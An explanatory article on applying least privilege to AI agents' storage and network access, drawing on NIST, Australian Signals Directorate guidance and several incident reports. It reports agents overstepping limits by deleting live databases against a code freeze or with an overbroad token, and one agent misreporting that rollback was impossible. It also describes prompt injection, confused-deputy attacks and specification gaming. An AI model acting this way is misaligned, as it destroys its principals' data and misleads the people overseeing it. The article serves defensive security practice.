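# Granting storage and network access to AI agents: how IT staff apply least privilege

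## What IT staff grant when they deploy an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with little or no human input between steps. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a web request. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists calendar management, security analysis and software deployment among the possible uses in companies. All of these require access to systems that the organisation already protects. The administrator is the member of IT staff who grants, limits and removes that access.

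Much of what the administrator grants consists of permissions. A permission is a rule that lets a given identity perform a given operation on a given resource, such as letting the payroll program read the staff table. The usual guide to how many to grant is least privilege, the principle that a program or user should hold only the permissions its task requires, and only while it requires them. NIST has so far published mostly questions about how to apply this principle to agents. In a NIST draft, Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that produced the draft, has since released a summary of the comments it received and is still collecting more, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity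 and Authorization*. On that page, "SI", for super intelligence, has largely replaced "AI".

### The parts of an agent, and where its actions meet a check

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file by itself. A surrounding program sends it the task and a description of the available tools, reads its output, runs whichever tool the output names, and adds the result to the text the model receives next. Memory holds notes from earlier steps or earlier runs. Credentials are secrets, such as passwords, keys or tokens, that prove the agent's identity to the systems it calls. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also lists planning workflows and outside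 data sources as parts of an agent.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools repeatedly in a loop. In its example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. Suppose the model's first output names the email search tool and the words to look for. The program that runs the loop can refuse the call if the administrator has left that tool off the agent's list of permitted tools. Otherwise it sends the search to the mail server with a credential, and the server checks whether that identity may read that mailbox. The server returns the matching messages and the model summarises them. No permission check applies to the summarising, because it touches nothing outside the model, so an agent with exactly the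 right permissions can still write a wrong summary. When the program tries to save the file, the operating system checks whether the agent's account may write to that folder.

Different systems make the checks in this example, and their checks may not agree. Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2006), in *Assessment of Access Control Systems*, note that operating systems protect files and directories, database systems protect tables and views, and most commercial applications have their own access control, which often works independently of both. So if an administrator blocks an agent from a database table, the agent may still be able to read the same rows through a reporting application.

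An instruction to the model ("never open the payroll folder") is much weaker than any of these checks. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model behaves probabilistically, so if it correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can work on the remaining 1%. Their 99% is an illustration, and the argument does not depend on the exact figure. They want ordinary code outside the model to do the check, because that code gives the same answer every time.

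It can be hard to find the right place for that code. Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks is little use because one click may open a page and another may approve a payment. The same paper describes ceLLMate, a research sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach) for browser agents. It applies its rules to the web requests that the clicks produce, where viewing a page can be distinguished from approving a payment.

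A system can check an agent's permissions at every call, or check them once when the agent starts and reuse the result. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against checking only once. In its scenario, an agent that handles support tickets gets broad access at start-up, and an attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent relies on. Because the system reuses the earlier approval, the attacker's requests reach account-management functions that should have required a fresh decision each time.

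### Amounts and rights

An administrator grants amounts of resources, such as gigabytes of disk, bandwidth or calls per hour, and rights to read, write, delete or connect. To enforce a quota, which is an upper limit on how much of a resource an identity may use, the computer counts what that identity has used. It enforces permissions by matching each request against a rule, usually regardless of the request's size.

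An agent's access rights can be far too broad while its resource limits are fine, and the reverse is also true. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security patches on company devices and has broad write access across the file system. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The fault lies entirely in the agent's access rights. Limits on disk space or call volume would not have helped, because deleting a log takes only a few calls and frees space.

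In another scenario from the same guidance, a small flaw in how several agents coordinate makes them replan repeatedly and pass vague subtasks back and forth, and the number of tool calls climbs until the system runs short of resources. The agents may have been right to have permission for every one of those calls, in which case tightening their permissions would not help. A limit on the rate of calls, which the guidance recommends, would interrupt the loop. Both scenarios are teaching examples that the agencies made up, so they show how such a failure would work but not how often it happens.

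A rate limit can sometimes reduce the harm from a permission that is too broad. If an agent may read a whole customer table but only a few hundred rows an hour, an attacker who takes over the agent gets the data slowly, and staff have a chance to notice. The limit helps much less with deletion, since a single call may do the damage.

### The vocabulary of access control

Security specialists describe any request for access in terms of a subject, an object and an operation. The subject makes the request, the object is the resource it concerns, and the operation is what the subject wants to do to the object, such as read, edit, copy or delete it. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, note that the subject, though usually pictured as a human, can also be an autonomous service or application acting on behalf of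 a person or organisation with the authority to perform the operation. An AI agent fits this description. A permission joins an operation to an object, so reading two files takes two permissions, and so does reading and deleting one file.

Authentication establishes that the subject is entitled to the identity it presents. Authorisation determines whether to allow what that subject has asked for. An agent with a valid token passes authentication, but the server must still decide whether this agent may delete this file. Hu and colleagues divide the authorisation mechanism into a policy decision point, which reaches a decision from the rules and the facts of the request, and a policy enforcement point, which carries it out.

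There are several ways to write the rules down.

An access-control list is attached to an object and shows which subjects may use that object and which operations each may perform. In an example from the 2006 assessment by Hu and colleagues, one file's list lets a user called Kathy read, write and execute the file.

A capability, by contrast, is a protected token that a subject holds, rather like a ticket. It identifies an object and the operations allowed on it. In an example from the same assessment, a user called Ann holds one capability to read and write File_A and another to write to File_C.

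Role-based access control attaches permissions to job roles, and people receive them by taking on a role. In a hospital, a doctor's role can include making diagnoses, prescribing medication and ordering laboratory tests, while a researcher's covers only gathering anonymous clinical information.

Attribute-based access control evaluates each request when it is made by comparing facts about the subject, the object and the circumstances, such as the time of day, with a policy. For example, a policy can let all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. A new nurse practitioner in that department gains access as soon as her employer records her post and department, without anyone editing the policy.

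The choice between access-control lists and capabilities affects what an administrator can find out later. Access-control lists make it easy to see who can use a given file, but finding everything a given user can reach means searching every list in the system. Capabilities make it easy to see everything a user can reach, but hard to see who can use a given file. An administrator who wants to know how much harm a misdirected agent could do needs to know everything it can touch, which is hard to find out with access-control lists.

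Read and write permissions can also be too coarse. Hu and colleagues give the example of a bank teller and an accounting supervisor who both need to read and write the same fields of a savings file. The teller may record deposits but not correct a completed transaction, and the supervisor may correct transactions but not start a deposit. File permissions would let each do the other's job, but the banking application can enforce the difference because it treats deposits and corrections as separate operations.

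### How an agent differs from an employee or a script

IT departments have long given access to people and to scheduled scripts, which are fixed lists of commands that a computer runs at set times. An AI agent is partly like each of these, but IT staff can make mistakes if they give it access the same way they would for either one.

An administrator can read a script before granting it any access, and can list every file it opens and every address it contacts. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed purpose and selects the permissions it requests, and an analyst can examine the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no fixed program to examine, because it receives a request in ordinary language and the model generates the steps as it runs. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that identical prompts can lead to different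 actions, because of randomness in the model or changes in the surrounding text, and that some agents start other agents to handle parts of the job. A test run is useful, but it shows only which folders the agent opened that time and cannot rule out others.

Employees also choose their own steps, and organisations can tolerate this partly because people work slowly. A clerk who has misunderstood an instruction works through files one at a time, and a colleague may well ask what is going on. Agents can work faster than people can monitor them, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns, so an agent may finish acting on a mistake before anyone looks at the log. Booth and colleagues also expect the scale and range of automated actions to grow very sharply as agents spread.

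Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. It is possible because the model receives both its task and its reading material as text, with no dependable barrier between them. An attacker might put instructions in a phishing email so that an agent monitoring the inbox downloads malware. A web page that turns up in a search can carry instructions in the same way. A script that compares two numbers is unaffected by a sentence printed next to them. Employees do fall for fraudulent emails, but most would hesitate if the small print on an invoice told them to do something.

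Developers cannot simply stop agents from following instructions they find while working, because agents need to do this. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent told to summarise one issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on another and summarises both, which is probably what the user wanted. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have trouble establishing an instruction's source. For administrators, this means that anyone who can put text in front of an agent may be able to influence how it uses its permissions, even without an account on the system.

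### An invoice-checking agent

In this example, which uses an invented company and invented figures, an AI agent checks supplier invoices each night. It reads 3,000 scanned invoices of 2 MB each, or 6 GB in total, in six batches of 500 (1 GB per batch). It compares each invoice with the matching purchase order in the accounting system, writes one 50 MB report, and flags mismatches for a person to review in the morning. Its task does not include paying suppliers or correcting records. Because suppliers write the invoices, most of what the agent reads comes from outside the company.

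Before the first run the administrator has to settle an amount and a right for nearly everything the agent touches.

| What the agent touches | Amount to decide | Right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned invoices | How many files it may read in a night | Whether it may only read them, or also move, rename or delete them |
| Working disk space | Whether to allow room for one batch, all six, or more | Whether it may delete its temporary copies, and who else may open them |
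| Accounting system | How many queries it may send, and how fast | Which records and fields it may see, and whether it may change any |
| Nightly report | How large a report may grow, and how many old ones to keep | Whether it may overwrite earlier reports or only add new ones |
| Network | How much data it may send out | Which addresses it may contact |
| Mismatch flags | How many messages it may send in a night | Whom it may send them to |

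The administrator also has to make some decisions that the table does not cover. One is whether to give the agent its own account or let it work under someone else's. Another is whether the agent's access should stay active during the day, since the job runs at night. Some night the fourth batch will stop halfway because the disk is full or the accounting system has refused a query. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the agent may request more access, who will answer at that hour, and how long the extra access lasts.

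## The principle of least privilege and what it means for an agent

### The 1975 principle and its companions

The rule that administrators usually apply to these decisions is half a century old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that programs and users "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses of privilege less likely. If someone does misuse a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check.

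Least privilege is one of eight design principles in the paper. The paper offered them because nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws, and testers who attacked the general-purpose systems of the time kept finding ways in. Some of the other principles matter just as much to an administrator setting up an agent.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses every request unless a rule permits it. The administrator writes these rules as an allowlist, a list of what the agent may do. If the administrator forgets to put a folder on the allowlist, the agent's job fails and someone soon complains. If the administrator instead keeps a list of forbidden folders and forgets one, the agent can still reach that folder, and nobody notices because its job runs normally.

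Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because someone may have changed the permissions since then. The support-ticket agent whose start-up approval is reused carries the same risk.

Separation of privilege requires two keys for one operation, so that a single accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to cause harm. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. A company can apply this to an agent by letting it propose a change to a supplier's bank details but requiring a person to approve it.

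Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while complete mediation had failed to thrive. That failure weakens least privilege too, because even carefully chosen permissions give no protection wherever the system doesn't check them.

The current US government control is close to the 1975 wording. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, includes a control called AC-6, under which organisations should allow users, and processes acting on their behalf, only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". NIST published the fifth revision in September 2020 and a minor update in August 2025. An AI agent that works for an employee is a process acting on a user's behalf,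 so the control appears to cover agents without change.

AC-6 has more specific additions. Under one, organisations periodically review privileges, since the need for them can lapse. Another covers software that runs with more privileges than the person who starts it, because that person may indirectly gain privileges that nobody assigned to them. An office assistant agent with access to every department's files would give indirect access to those files to any employee who can ask it questions.

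### Comparing what an agent needs with what it has

Under strict least privilege, an administrator grants an agent exactly the permissions its task needs. Any additional permission is excess access, and the task fails if a needed permission is missing.

Suppose the invented company's administrator saves time by giving the invoice agent the same role as an accounts clerk. The invented example below shows what might result.

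| Permission | In G? | In N? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read scanned invoices | Yes | Yes | Works |
| Read purchase orders | Yes | Yes | Works |
| Create a report file | Yes | Yes | Works |
| Delete scanned invoices | Yes | No | Excess |
| Change purchase orders | Yes | No | Excess |
| Change suppliers' bank details | Yes | No | Excess |
| Send flags to the review queue | No | Yes | Missing |

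The administrator will learn about the missing permission the next morning, when no flags arrive. The excess permissions produce no error message, so they may stay in place for years. An administrator who responds only to complaints will therefore keep adding permissions and rarely remove any.

The number of permissions in G minus N is a poor measure of danger because some permissions allow much more harm than others. An attacker who can change bank details could redirect every payment to a supplier, while read access to last year's reports may hardly matter.

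Sometimes the available permissions are too coarse to match N. The agent needs to read tonight's 3,000 invoices. If they sit in a folder with, say, 40,000 older ones and the system grants access by folder, the smallest workable grant also includes the older files, which the agent does not need. A separate folder for each night's invoices removes that excess. NIST similarly advises organisations to consider creating additional roles and accounts where least privilege requires it. Here that would mean giving the agent an "invoice checker" role instead of the clerk's.

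G and N can also change over time. Suppose the nightly run lasts from 1 a.m. to 3 a.m. and the agent writes its report in the last minute. If the agent holds its permissions all day, its permission to create report files is excess for 1,439 of the day's 1,440 minutes, and its permission to read purchase orders is excess for 22 hours. Access that stays active whether or not the agent is working is called standing access. Under just-in-time access, a system grants a permission when a task needs it and withdraws it when the task ends.

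An agent makes no mistakes while it is idle, but a thief who has stolen its credentials can still use its standing access at noon. During the run, the agent spends almost two hours reading text that suppliers wrote, and an instruction hidden in that text could cause it to misuse any permission it holds then.

NIST's catalogue includes a control that restricts an account to certain days or hours, and this one setting would remove most of the excess access in the example. Withdrawing access in finer steps is harder. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the problem of an owner revoking access to a file while someone is using it. Letting that person finish may expose sensitive information, but cutting them off at once may badly disrupt their work. Similarly, an agent that loses write access while writing a report leaves it unfinished.

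### Ideas that resemble least privilege

Need-to-know is the military rule that people may see only the information their duties require. Saltzer and Schroeder cite it as an example of least privilege. Least privilege also covers what a program may change, delete or start. Need-to-know would limit which fields of a purchase order the invoice agent may see, but would not determine whether it may delete scans.

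Separation of duties divides a process among different people so that none of them can abuse it alone. It can forbid something that least privilege allows. If the company extends the agent's task to paying the invoices it has checked, permission to pay becomes part of N and is no longer excess. Separation of duties would still forbid it, because the same agent would both check and pay the invoices. NIST gives separation of duties its own control, AC-5, under which staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions that record how that access is used.

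The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend dividing work between agents, for instance by having one read and another act. Two agents may give less protection than two employees, though, because if both run on the same model and read the same invoice, text that deceives one may well deceive the other. For high-stakes actions, the agencies want a person's approval as well as agreement among agents.

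Zero trust is an approach to network security in which systems verify every request, including those from inside the company's network. Zero-trust designs normally include least privilege, but verifying a request is separate from deciding what to permit. A system could correctly confirm the invoice agent's identity at every request and still let it change bank details if G included that permission.

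Limits on autonomy restrict how much an agent may decide without a person. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes security guidance, uses "least agency" to mean that an agent should have no more autonomy than its task requires. For example, two invoice agents could have the same permissions, but one sends its flags on its own while the other waits for a clerk to approve each one.

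### Permission and authority

An agent's authority is everything it can bring about, including through other programs and people. It can be much larger than its list of permissions suggests.

A hypothetical HR agent answers employees' questions about their pay. It has permission to read the salary table and send email, and its task requires both, so it seems to have no unnecessary permissions. Yet it can email the whole table to a newspaper, which has no permission to read it. An administrator who checks who can read the table will find only the HR agent and the HR staff.

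Saltzer and Schroeder treated this as the problem of controlling information after releasing it. In their example, someone gives income information to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Computer systems that could enforce such limits were rare and incomplete in 1975. One of them, ADEPT, gave a program's output the highest classification of anything the program had read. For the HR agent, this method would mark every message the agent wrote after opening the salary table as salary data, and the mail server could refuse to send such messages outside the company. It would also block a harmless reply to a job applicant if the agent had opened the table earlier for another reason.

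A simpler fix is to narrow the two permissions. If the agent can email only the employee who asked, a hidden instruction can no longer make it send the salary table to a newspaper, but could still make it send that employee a colleague's salary. Letting the agent read only the asking employee's row prevents that too. The original permissions therefore gave the agent more access than it needed, which was hard to see because the labels "read salaries" and "send email" were so broad.

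Narrower permissions do not help when the extra authority comes through another program. *Least Necessary*, by Blockchain Commons, explains the basic case, in which a user who is not allowed to open a resource can still run a program that is. It quotes the computer scientist Mark Miller, who wrote in 2006 that the 1975 principle of least privilege could mean either "least permission" or "least authority", and that the difference between them is enormous.

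If a second program read the invoice agent's nightly report and paid every invoice marked as matching, the agent could cause a payment by marking a false invoice as a match, even though it has no permission to pay anyone. A review of the agent's permissions would not reveal this, because the only relevant one is permission to create a report, which the agent needs.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) criticised earlier analyses of access control for considering only how access rights are arranged. What programs do with their rights also matters. If the payment program waits for a clerk's signature, the invoice agent has much less authority, even though no permissions have changed.

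An agent can also gain access by changing the permissions that restrict it. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to find out whether a user could get at a file, one has to check whether he has access, whether he may change who has access, whether he may change who may make that change, and so on. The Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. Even with this prohibition, an employee or another agent might still make the change at the agent's request.

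In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) tries to measure this wider reach. "Least autonomy" mostly concerns what agents can bring about together, rather than how often a person must approve their actions. Parisel presents it as a complement to least privilege, for cases that reviewing permissions one at a time may miss. For example, an agent may be unable to read sensitive data but able to approve someone else's access to it, or it may be able to influence agents that have permissions it lacks.

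The method arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0. In a simple case, departments are at depth 1 and folders or databases are below them. The distance between two different resources is 1/2^(2D + 1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. Two folders in the finance department have D = 1, so their distance is 1/8. A finance folder and an HR table share only the company itself, so D = 0 and their distance is 1/2. Parisel multiplies the distance by a factor between 1 and 2 that reflects how sensitive the resources are.

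One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. When they share a file, the strength of the influence is the largest weighted distance between anything the first agent may write and anything the second may read. The company picks a threshold, and all links at least that strong go into a graph. An agent's effective autonomy then includes the actions of every agent it can reach through the graph.

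Suppose the HR agent also reads the invoice agent's reports to answer questions about expenses. If the company gives the salary table a factor of 1.75, the invoice agent's influence on the HR agent is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. This exceeds the threshold of 0.5 (another invented figure), so the link goes into the graph. A reviewer would then see that a hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice might pass through the nightly report to an agent that can read salaries and send email.

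The same threshold would miss the payment program, even if the company counted it as an agent. If that program reads only finance folders, the influence on it cannot exceed 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. Parisel acknowledges that the distance measures how far apart resources lie in the organisation, not how serious an operation is. The company could lower the threshold, but reviewers would have more links to examine. The sensitivity factors and the threshold are policy choices. The paper demonstrates the method on an illustrative company, so nobody yet knows how well it identifies dangerous connections in a real one.

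### The argument for applying the principle to agents

The argument for limiting agents in this way is short, though every step is open to objection. An agent can make a mistake, or someone can steer it, but it cannot directly do what it lacks permission to do. Removing permissions that its task does not need therefore reduces the possible harm without hindering the work, so an administrator should remove them.

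**An agent can err or be steered.** At an agent's volume, even a very low error rate produces errors. The invoice agent handles about 1.1 million invoices a year, so if it took a wrong action on one in 100,000 (an invented rate), it would do so about 11 times a year. This is a reason to limit an agent's access even if companies already let employees hold plenty of access they never use. Better models would make such errors rarer without changing what an error can reach.

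An agent can also cause harm by pursuing its goal, not just by making a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime and which disables security updates because they require reboots. A more capable agent might find shortcuts like this more easily. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so a good test record is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary software.

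An agent cannot directly do what it lacks permission to do, as long as the permission checks work. The break-ins of the 1970s show that they may not. An agent may also be able to get other programs to do what it cannot do itself. Removing a permission therefore reduces risk by less than it might seem. It is still worth doing, because an agent that has to exploit a flaw or go through another program has more chances to fail and to leave a trace.

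An agent can cause harm without having excess access. When the invoice agent wrongly marks an invoice as matching, it uses only the permissions its task requires. Least privilege does not prevent this error, so the company has to catch it by checking the agent's output.

**Unneeded permissions add nothing to the task.** This step is the hardest to defend, because it assumes that someone can tell which permissions are unneeded. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2004) argues that programmers commonly grant excess authority so that software will work, and that treating security as a separate concern fails because it is done without knowing what the least authority is. The problem is worse with an agent, because nobody knows which permissions it needs until it has planned, and the plan may change as it reads.

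For example, suppose that one night an invoice is lower than its purchase order because of a credit note. The invoice agent could resolve the mismatch if it could read the folder containing the note, but nobody thought to give it that access, which it wouldn't need on most nights. The agent therefore flags the invoice, and a clerk spends ten minutes on it in the morning.

An administrator can restrict an agent's permissions before it plans anything, without knowing exactly which ones it will need. The administrator can remove every permission except those that an acceptable way of doing the task could use. For example, an agent checking invoices might need to read credit notes, but no acceptable way of checking invoices involves changing bank details. The administrator still doesn't know which of the remaining permissions tonight's run will leave unused, and some systems try to remove those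 while the agent works.

This reply is strong for a narrow job such as checking invoices, where U is small, but weak for a general office assistant that may receive any request. U could then include most of the company's systems, so removing access to everything outside it would achieve little. General assistants are also the agents whose excess access could do the most damage.

An agent's permissions have to be based on the task that the company authorised. If they are based on the agent's current plan, an attacker who changes the plan also changes the permissions. For example, an invoice might say "confirm the supplier's identity in the payroll file", and a system that fitted permissions to the plan would grant access to that file. Basing permissions on the authorised task makes agents less useful in some cases, because they can also discover a legitimate need while reading, as with the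 linked GitLab issue that Christodorescu and colleagues describe.

Limiting an agent's permissions takes work, because someone has to work out the list, keep it up to date and deal with jobs that stop at 2 a.m. for lack of a permission. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their eight principles, under the name psychological acceptability, so that people would routinely apply protection correctly. If narrowing permissions is too much trouble, administrators are likely to grant broad ones.

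An administrator who is unsure about a permission can roughly compare the cost of refusing it with the risk of granting it. Suppose the agent needs credit notes one night in 50, and the clerk loses £5 worth of time whenever it lacks them. Refusing the permission then costs an average of 10p a night. If the chance of misuse is one in 100,000 a night and misuse would cost £1,000, granting it costs an average of 1p a night. On these invented figures, the administrator should grant it. Permission to change bank details saves nothing, so even a tiny risk is reason enough to refuse it.

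Nobody knows the chance of misuse accurately, so this comparison settles only the clear cases, and IT staff have to judge the others. Granting the credit-note permission every night departs from strict least privilege, since the agent rarely needs it. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed for such departures. They regarded their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and a violation as a reason to review the design carefully.

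### What national agencies and the Singapore Consensus recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which goes beyond least privilege. An agent that ran a power station could satisfy least privilege if it held exactly the permissions it needed. The agencies want organisations to choose tasks for which the needed permissions are themselves fairly harmless. They also suggest considering other ways to handle a repetitive task, including dropping it if it has little value.

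It is unclear whether the invoice agent would qualify. It changes no accounting records and a person reviews its flags, but invoices contain prices and bank details that the company may regard as sensitive. The agencies leave this judgement to each organisation and advise it to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and how easily someone could reverse them.

The agencies want an agent's access limited to the exact resources, operations and times that its approved task requires. Their examples of overly broad permissions include a calendar agent that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They recommend that organisations start with little access and little autonomy, expand both in stages, and cut them back after failures. They present this caution as appropriate while security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature.

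Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put more weight on changing an agent's permissions as it works. Their 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities in AI safety and followed a meeting organised by Singapore that May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. A companion report on managing AI agents lists least privilege first among its ten principles. Under this principle, an agent gets only the permissions it needs for its current task and context, and these change as the task does. Any increase requires explicit authorisation, and the agent should not simply inherit it from broad permissions assigned at deployment.

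G should change with N throughout the task. This partly answers the objection that nobody knows N in advance, but it relies on a person or program to judge each increase correctly. The companion report cites OpenAI's view that an agent should be unable to take some actions at all and should need a person's fresh approval for others. The first kind of limit avoids the risk of misjudging an increase because it allows none.

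Bengio and colleagues describe least privilege as one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement on managing agents, though not yet as an enforceable regulation. Experts' agreement on the practice does not show how much harm it prevents. They also note that the evidence behind the report's ten principles varies considerably in maturity.

The companion report divides the work among several parties. Agent developers should tie permissions to the current task rather than to the agent's lasting identity, and should add checks that run before each tool call. Deployers, the organisations that use agents, should adapt the limits to their own setting, decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and prevent agents from running with excessive access to the host machine. Cloud platforms should supply isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

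If the invented company bought its invoice agent from a vendor and ran it on a cloud service, its administrator would do the deployer's part and rely on the developer and the cloud platform for theirs. If the administrator instead installed an open-source agent on the company's own server, no cloud platform would supply the isolation, and the developer would have no control over how the company ran the agent. The companion report describes Huawei Cloud's security advice about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Without isolation, OpenClaw runs directly on the host machine with the user's own permissions, and an attacker who takes over the agent gains full control of that machine.

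## What goes wrong when an agent has more access than it needs

### Four routes to harm

An agent can hold permissions it does not need for years without causing harm. But those permissions make the damage worse, in different ways, if the agent makes a mistake, an attacker plants an instruction in what it reads, a thief steals its credentials, or the agent reaches its goal by means nobody intended.

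Suppose the invoice agent tries to delete its temporary copies after a batch and gets the folder name wrong. If it may delete only inside its own working folder, at worst it loses a night's work and the administrator reruns the job. An agent with an accounts clerk's role is equally likely to make this mistake, but it could delete the original scans.

An attacker who plants instructions in text the agent reads can misuse any permission the agent holds but doesn't need. Unneeded read access also gives the attacker more places to plant instructions. If the invoice agent can also read the company's general inbox, anyone with an email address, not just a supplier, can send it text.

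The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. This makes the agent a confused deputy, a program with broad permissions that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The logs look normal because the agent made the changes under its own identity.

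Someone who steals an agent's credential can use every permission it grants, including those the agent has never used. The thief can bypass the agent, so the model's training, its instructions and the surrounding program's list of permitted tools offer no protection. The only remaining checks are on the servers that accept the credential. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect poorly. Monitoring software that has learned an agent's normal behaviour may also fail to notice an impostor.

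Agents sometimes satisfy the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose, which is called specification gaming. If the company told the invoice agent to minimize mismatches between invoices and purchase orders, and the agent could edit the orders, it could change each order to match its invoice. Excess access makes harm more likely here, as well as more serious, because it makes this shortcut possible. If the agent lacked permission to edit orders, the attempt would fail and the log would show a refused request.

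The four incidents below involved no attacker, so they are evidence about mistakes and about agents doing tasks in ways nobody intended. They provide little evidence of how often attackers exploit agents.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from requests in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

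The agent needed a database it could safely experiment on, but it had direct access to the live one because Replit then used a single database for both testing and real data. SaaStr had not realised this. The freeze was only an instruction to the model. Lemkin repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but the platform had no way to enforce it.

After the deletion, the agent wrongly reported that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. TechTarget reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the proper internal documents. The agent therefore had permission to delete a live database without being able to read the instructions for restoring it.

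When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent answered that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. Press reports repeated this, but it is weak evidence. A model asked to explain its actions generates a plausible explanation that may not match the actual cause, and this agent had already been wrong about the rollback. The reason for the deletion is therefore uncertain, but the agent's access clearly made it possible. Replit has since separated the development database from the production database, which holds live data. According to its documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database.

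PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its live database in nine seconds on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes, and needed access only to that copy.

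On the developer's computer, however, the agent found a token for Railway, the company that hosted the database. According to Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent treated deleting a storage volume as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem and used the token to delete the live volume. The token's scope, the set of operations and resources it was valid for, covered everything in the customer's account.

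heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reported that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the company had created the token only to add and remove custom web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab accepts much of this. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its set-up process did not make that choice obvious, and the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

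A narrower token might not have removed all the unneeded access. The tokens Abdelwahab describes for direct use limit access to a workspace, a project or an environment, but they don't appear to limit which actions are allowed there. A token for the staging environment alone could not have reached the live database. But if PocketOS needed to manage domains on its live service, even a token limited to the live environment may have included the power to delete volumes there. Railway also has a method with finer permissions, which it designed for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

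Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but they could not undo one made through its API, the interface programs use to send requests. In a support thread called *Postgress volume lost*, another customer had already asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee had replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

The deletion also made PocketOS's recent backups look unavailable, and the latest one it could find was three months old. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but Tom's Hardware reported that the company had restored it, apparently in full, by 27 April. PocketOS was lucky, because the recovery went beyond what Railway's documentation promised. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and it has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

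### The AWS outage and the gym booking

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had helped cause an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption.

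Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief, affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon also denied that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

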